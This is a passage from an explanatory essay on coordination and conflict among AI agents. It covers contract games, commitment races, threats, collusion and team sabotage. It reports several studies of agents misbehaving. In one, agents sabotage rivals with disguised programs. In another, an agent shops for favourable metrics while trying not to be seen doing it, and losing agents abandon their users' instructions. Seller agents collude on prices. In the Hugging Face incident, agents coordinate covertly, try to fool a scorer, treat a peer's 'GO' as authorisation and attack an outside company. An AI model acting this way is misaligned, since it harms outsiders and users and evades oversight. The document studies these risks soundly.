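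The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but these promises aren't binding. Across six models, players failed to pay 32% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always kept its promises, while Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of them, whether by choice or because it had run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a language model turned the agreement into code that listed who would pay for which square, and software enforced it. In another, the conversation served as the contract, and a language model judged whether it covered each move. In a third, players agreed to transfer points if one of them reached the goal.

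Coded contracts covering squares on the board raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a coded contract and 46% with a conversational one. The conversational contracts covered as many squares as the coded ones, but usually not enough to finish. The players then proposed fewer of the extra trades they needed, often reasoning that the contract already covered them.

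The contracts worked less well on asymmetric boards, where Red could finish alone and Blue needed Red's help. Without a contract, no model reached a result on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they had never interacted. Coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's.

A better deal was possible. If Red takes a shortest route using only its own chips, it scores 70 and Blue scores 0. If Red instead pays for one of Blue's squares and, in return, Blue pays for two squares on a different route for Red, Red scores 75 and Blue scores 65. To find this deal, Red has to plan the contract and the new route together, and Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models failed to do so. In 49% of cases, the models settled for giving each player the same number of squares. When contracts were over points, only one player was due to receive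 any on 39% of asymmetric boards.

If Red and Blue shared a goal, Red would pay for Blue's square without a deal, because doing so raises the total from 70 to 135 even if Blue gives nothing in return and one more chip is wasted. An agent with a private goal has to find an arrangement that rewards it for helping, and these models, none of them recent, were poor at finding one.

### Agreeing on one agreement

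The folk theorem shows that many agreements can be stable, so the parties may fail to settle on one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think ordinary talk will usually solve the problem, and the votes in CoopEval worked in much the same way. Talk helps less when the parties disagree about what is fair. On an asymmetric board, Blue may propose an equal split while Red thinks its stronger position entitles it to more.

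Agents that disagree about what is fair can limit the damage by sometimes accepting a deal they consider unfair. Suppose two agents can share 10, and B considers 5 each fair. B can bind itself to accept a demand for 6 with a probability of 80%. A would then average 4.8 by demanding 6, less than the 5 it could get by asking for an even split, so it has no reason to try to exploit B. If A sincerely considers 6 fair and demands it, the two still reach a deal 80% of the time.

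### Racing to commit first

When agents can bind themselves, each may also have a reason to do so first. Suppose two agents want the same time slot on a machine, and each can insist or yield.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −10 each (a costly dispute) | 3 for A, 1 for B |
| **A yields** | 1 for A, 3 for B | 2 each |

If A binds itself to insist and B learns of this in time, B does best to yield, and A gets 3. B has the same reason to bind itself first. If both do so before hearing from the other, each loses 10. Researchers call this a commitment race, and agents in one have an incentive to commit early, when they know least about each other.

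Conditional commitments help if agents wait to read each other's before acting. A could commit to yield if B's program also yields, and to insist otherwise. But an agent can still submit a program that insists regardless of what it reads, and an agent that punishes that program also loses 10. A more dependable remedy is to enforce only what Dafoe and colleagues call multilateral commitments, which take effect when every party consents. An agent then gains nothing by signing first. This works on a platform that controls the means of commitment, but not against an agent that can bind itself elsewhere.

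### Threats

The same devices can enforce threats. Without one, A's threat to start a dispute unless B pays would hardly be credible, because A would lose 10 by carrying it out. If A can bind itself to the threat, B is better off paying anything up to 11 than facing the dispute. The economist Thomas Schelling described this use of irreversible commitment in 1956, as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts.

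B can respond by binding itself never to give in to such threats. If A knows this beforehand, making the threat can only hurt A. If A has already committed, both lose 10, so each side again has a reason to commit first. B's policy also has to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. A supplier that won't deliver without payment makes its action depend on the customer's, but it isn't threatening anyone. One possible test is whether the agent would have a reason to take the harmful action even if doing so couldn't influence the other side. The supplier would still have a reason to keep its goods, but A would have no reason to start a dispute.

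Safe Pareto improvements, an idea from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, make failed bargaining less harmful without settling who should win. The two principals tell their agents to choose as they otherwise would, but agree to replace the worst outcome with a milder one. In the example, a dispute might go to an arbitrator, so that each principal loses 1 instead of 10. Neither principal ends up worse off, however the agents would have played, and both gain whenever a dispute would have occurred.

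The instruction to choose as before is essential. In the original game, the equilibrium when both agents follow the same rule is to insist one time in twelve, which gives each an average of 1.92. If each loses only 1 in a dispute and the agents adjust to this, they insist one time in three and the average falls to 1.67. If they still insist one time in twelve, the average rises to 1.98. Each principal would be tempted to let its own agent exploit the smaller loss, because an agent that always insisted would average 2.67 against one that still insisted one time in twelve. The instructions therefore have to be binding and visible to both sides. The principals may also disagree about which improvement to adopt.

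### Checking code and goals

All these devices rely on agents being able to tell what the others have committed to. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing a strategy or a model's source code may be impractical, and *Conditional Recall* adds that an agent might change its code after others inspect it. Even complete access to a neural network's weights doesn't show another agent what the network will do.

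A short program that holds the payment or carries out the action can let agents make an agreement without understanding each other's minds, since the other side has to check only the program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes this approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of strategies written in code. The approach suits agreements about payments and access better than those about the quality of someone's work, which is hard to assess with software.

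The check doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with partners that pass a test for conditional cooperators, and the test is right with probability v. Two conditional cooperators then average v each, while a defector averages 1.5(1 − v) against a conditional cooperator. The conditional cooperators do better than the defector if v is above 0.6. At 88% accuracy, the averages are 0.88 and 0.18. The test could be much less accurate against code that someone wrote to pass it.

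Duclaux and colleagues studied such partial transparency by giving each program only a belief about which program it faces. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased how much cooperation equilibria could support and how much emerged under selection. Merging remains the most speculative of these proposals because goals are harder to verify than actions. The parties would have to know their successor's goals, and developers can't yet reliably determine the goals of their own models.

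### Deals that private information blocks

Agents may also miss a good deal because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A can do a job that is worth 10 to B. The job costs A either 2 or 8, with equal probability, and only A knows which. A accepts any offer that at least covers its cost. If B offers 8, A always accepts and B gains 2. If B offers 2, A accepts half the time and B gains 8 × 0.5 = 4 on average. B therefore offers 2, and they make no deal when the cost is 8, even though the job would have created a gain of 2.

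Binding commitments alone don't remove this problem. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) shows that when players have private information, conditional commitments can achieve only outcomes in which no player gains by misreporting that information. For example, if B promised to cover whatever cost A reported, A would always report 8.

Conditional disclosure lets A prove its cost, for example by opening its records, but only to a partner that has committed to how it will use the information. If A revealed a cost of 2 without this commitment, B would offer 2 and A would gain nothing. If B instead commits to pay the proven cost plus 10% of the gain, the deal always goes ahead. A gains 0.8 when its cost is 2 and 0.2 when it is 8, and B gains 4.5 on average instead of 4. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves that, under certain conditions, such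 devices allow agents to reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator.

Disclosure requires evidence that the other side can check. An agent can prove what its records contain, but it may have no way to prove how much its principal values a result or how hard it expects a task to be. Agents with a shared goal could tell each other these things without proof.

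## What happens when goals conflict, or when the shared goal harms others?

Contracts and mediators can help agents with different goals only if the agents notice the conflict and look for an agreement. Even when they find one, people outside the group may pay for it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together.
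- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for any other.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

In one example of miscoordination, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When the experimenters trained one model on American rules (move right) and the other on Indian rules (move left), the pair failed in 31 of 40. In an experiment on conflict, groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

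Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents are better at acting on their incentives.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic deliberately created a conflict in its August 2026 study, after noticing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of one model had to move the same Python program, each to a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

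With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the others were only following their own instructions. The agents then sabotaged each other by locking rivals out of the shared machine and running programs that kept shutting down the rivals' work. Some of these programs were disguised as harmless ones.

A run could end by force (one agent locked the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or by a truce that all three accepted. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Agents that reached a truce had usually realised that their instructions conflicted. In many of these runs, they apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

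The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that willingness to cooperate doesn't simply rise with other abilities, because a more capable model can also take forceful action sooner.

The experiment tested one scenario, using only copies of the same Claude model. Copies may find a truce easily because they reason alike, but their similarity can also hurt them. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that Anthropic ran, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

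### Whom does the tournament serve?

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner take over. In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent expected Rust to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

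This worked well as an agreement between agents, because it ended the fighting and the losers kept their word. But the users whose instructions were at stake had no say in it.

Suppose each user gains 10 from a program in the language they asked for, 4 from one in either of the other languages, and 0 if the program stays in Python. If the Rust agent has an 80% chance of winning and the others 10% each, its user can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Each of the other users can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. All three do better than if the agents had kept fighting and the program had stayed in Python, though the two likely losers might have insisted on a fairer test.

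Suppose one user asked for TypeScript because nobody on their team can maintain anything else, and a program in another language would leave them 5 worse off. That user can expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 and would rather keep the Python version. The agents would have to ask to learn this, because a performance test can't reveal it. The tournament therefore serves the winner's user, but it serves the losers' users only if they would have accepted it. The losing agents had no authority to make this concession, just as the agents that promised favours on an employee's behalf had no authority to do so.

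Anthropic describes a tension between autonomy and oversight. Developers want agents that can resolve problems without supervision but that also stop and ask when their instructions are ambiguous.

### A teammate with another goal

A conflict is harder to notice when one member of a team sounds cooperative but acts otherwise. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using teams of four GPT-5.4-mini agents in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each team had three minutes to make as many soups as possible. Two agents fetched ingredients, one sliced them, and one cooked and served. They could chat while they worked.

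In most conditions, a hidden instruction made Player 2, who fetched tomatoes, misbehave about 30% of the time. Player 2 either agreed to do one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left half-prepared food in inconvenient places. Nothing its teammates said could change this, so they could recover only by reorganising their work around it. The table shows averages over 90 runs per condition.

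| Player 2's behaviour | Soups made | Actions before teammates mentioned a problem | Runs in which one message named Player 2 and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 7.4 | – | – |
| **Breaks its promises** | 6.0 | 47 | 61% |
| **Takes over others' jobs** | 6.3 | 42 | 54% |
| **Misplaces food** | 4.7 | 77 | 31% |

Teammates eventually singled out Player 2 in 88% to 97% of runs, but this often didn't help. Misplacing food did the most damage, and was the only misbehaviour that clearly lowered output in all three kitchen layouts. Its effects appeared several steps later, when the cook had no tomato slices and couldn't tell why. In 64 of the 90 runs with misplaced food, teammates repeated the same request to Player 2 without adding new information.

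Broken promises were easier to handle because anyone could compare what Player 2 had said with what it did next. In nearly half of their corrections, teammates changed their own plans to cover for Player 2 instead of telling it what to do.

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when one message identifies both the culprit and the problem. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing three kinds of misbehaviour that also differ in other ways. For example, misplaced food might be harder to work around regardless of what anyone said about it. The basic pattern does seem robust, since misplaced food again did the most damage and took the longest to notice with four other models, including Gemini 3 Flash and one from the Qwen family.

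### The price of suspicion

Heo and colleagues also tried prompting agents to identify and directly confront whoever was causing a breakdown. Output rose from 2.7 soups to 4.8 when Player 2 misplaced food, but fell from 8.0 to 5.0 (37.5%) when Player 2 was cooperative. The agents had started to treat ordinary delays as somebody's fault, and each accusation interrupted the work of both the accuser and the accused.

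On these figures, the suspicious prompt adds 2.1 soups if Player 2 misplaces food and loses 3.0 if Player 2 cooperates. It is therefore worth using only if the chance that Player 2 misplaces food is above 3.0/(3.0 + 2.1) ≈ 59%. The gain is also uncertain, because the comparison uses 30 pairs of runs per condition. In the larger set of 90 runs, teams in which Player 2 misplaced food averaged 4.7 soups under the ordinary prompt, almost as many as with the suspicious prompt.

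Agents can sometimes detect a bad teammate from the evidence alone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

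This gives designers a reason to let agents' knowledge overlap, even though doing so duplicates some work. If only one agent has looked at something, its teammates have nothing to check its report against.

### Sellers that stop competing

In the cases so far, the members of the group pay for its failures. In a market, outsiders pay when the group succeeds.

Suppose four sellers can each buy an item for 10. Of 100 buyers, 60 would pay up to 20 for one and 40 would pay up to 15. Competition pushes the price down to about 10. If the sellers coordinate, they profit most by charging 20 and losing the 40 buyers who would pay only up to 15.

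| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| **20** | 600 | 0 | 600 |

No price would earn the sellers more than 600, so their coordination efficiency, measured among themselves, is 100%. The buyers lose 800, of which 600 goes to the sellers. The other 200 goes to no one, because 40 people no longer buy something they value above its cost.

The sellers don't need a shared goal to keep this up. At a price of 20, each earns 150 per round. A seller that charges slightly less can take almost the whole 600 in one round, but earns nothing afterward if the others respond by permanently cutting their price to 10. A seller that expects at least four rounds therefore does better by keeping the price high. With eight sellers, it would have to expect at least eight rounds.

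Anthropic ran a game of this kind with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. They still colluded without any direct communication, by watching a public list of prices and matching each other to the penny.

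*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, in which sellers openly agree, from tacit collusion, in which they only adapt to each other's prices. Explicit collusion is easier to detect because it leaves readable messages, but training agents to avoid such messages could push them towards tacit or hidden methods. Tacit collusion also predates language models. The paper cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in local markets with two or three competitors rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that could not communicate with each other.

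Collusion is easier to sustain among a few similar sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices repeatedly without communicating. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two that both plan for the long term | 22% |
| One long-term and one short-term planner | 10% |
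| Two with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three long-term planners | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

A market with many sellers who have different goals and information therefore offers buyers some protection, though a difference in model size alone does not. It is unclear how far this protection extends, since Anthropic saw collusion in groups of three to eight. The two experiments used different models and gave sellers different information. Collusion may also be hard to break up once it has formed. Using a different task, Cahyono (2026) found in *Sticky Collusion* that agents often kept colluding after the reward for it stopped, and that while the reward lasted, an agent that replaced one of them often joined in.

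### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission and harmed outsiders. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on difficult cybersecurity tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research give an independent account in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

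The agents began with separate tasks, but many of them had been given an impossible one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. The agents looked for a general way to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. They did not share a goal in the strict sense, because each was trying to pass its own test, but such a method could have helped them all.

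The agents organised themselves quickly. In five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a leading coordinator and sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of each other's way. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Coordination was still far from perfect, as some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked the work of others.

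Some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the group, but many of them had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budget, and pressured agents that expected the scorer to reject them anyway. Such agents might have volunteered even if they cared only about their own scores, so their volunteering is not strong evidence of devotion to a shared goal. However, METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help peers.

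OpenAI lists agents adopting each other's goals as one cause of the incident. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting information and access that might help the group. One agent hesitated because the action it was considering was unauthorised and outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

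More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. Others refused, including a few that called the attack unethical and left, and some that took steps to stop the transfer of private data. METR's figures are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

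The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face and broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. None of this improved their scores. Most already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so the group worked hard, and in many ways efficiently, on a problem that did not exist.

### A benefit to secure or a hazard to contain?

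Some researchers see efficient coordination mainly as a benefit that developers have yet to achieve. Anthropic argues that making models more intelligent, or aligning each one well on its own, doesn't automatically produce coordination. It wants researchers to work on the problem before interactions between agents outnumber those between people. The fight over the Python program supports this view, since agents that coordinated better did less damage. Understanding AI adds that the speed of large groups of agents could be especially valuable in research. Noam Brown, for example, does not rule out that they could triple the speed of AI research.

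Others stress that coordination also makes a group better at pursuing bad goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared discoveries and specialised, just as Anthropic's 45 agents did when they searched open-source software for security flaws. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* says that agents can use commitments for malicious purposes too. Understanding AI asks whether outsiders could trick agents trained to collaborate into working against their own users, or whether agents could talk each other into goals that no user wanted.

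Whether better coordination is worth having depends on how often the group's goal is bad and how much harm the coordination then adds. Suppose it adds 100 to the good a group does when its goal is good, and 300 to the harm it does when its goal is bad. If p is the probability of a bad goal, the average gain is 100(1 − p) − 300p, which is positive only if p is below 25%. If the added harm were 9,900 instead of 300, p would have to be below 1%.

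Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and on the message board a harmful goal spread to most of the agents that encountered it. An estimate of p for one agent therefore can't be combined with an assumption that the other members would outvote that agent.

OpenAI now trains its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. It also monitors the reasoning of its more capable agents during training and tests. It found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Those protections were missing in July.

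Making agents more distrustful in general would also do harm, as the cooking teams showed. Anthropic notes that an agent that believes a liar needs to be more sceptical, while a group that ignores the one member with the decisive fact needs to be less so. People handle this with institutions such as reputation, courts and peer review, which make trust depend on the source and the evidence. Agents could start more simply, by distinguishing information from permission. A teammate can supply facts that others can check, but the agent that posted GO had no authority to approve an attack on another company.
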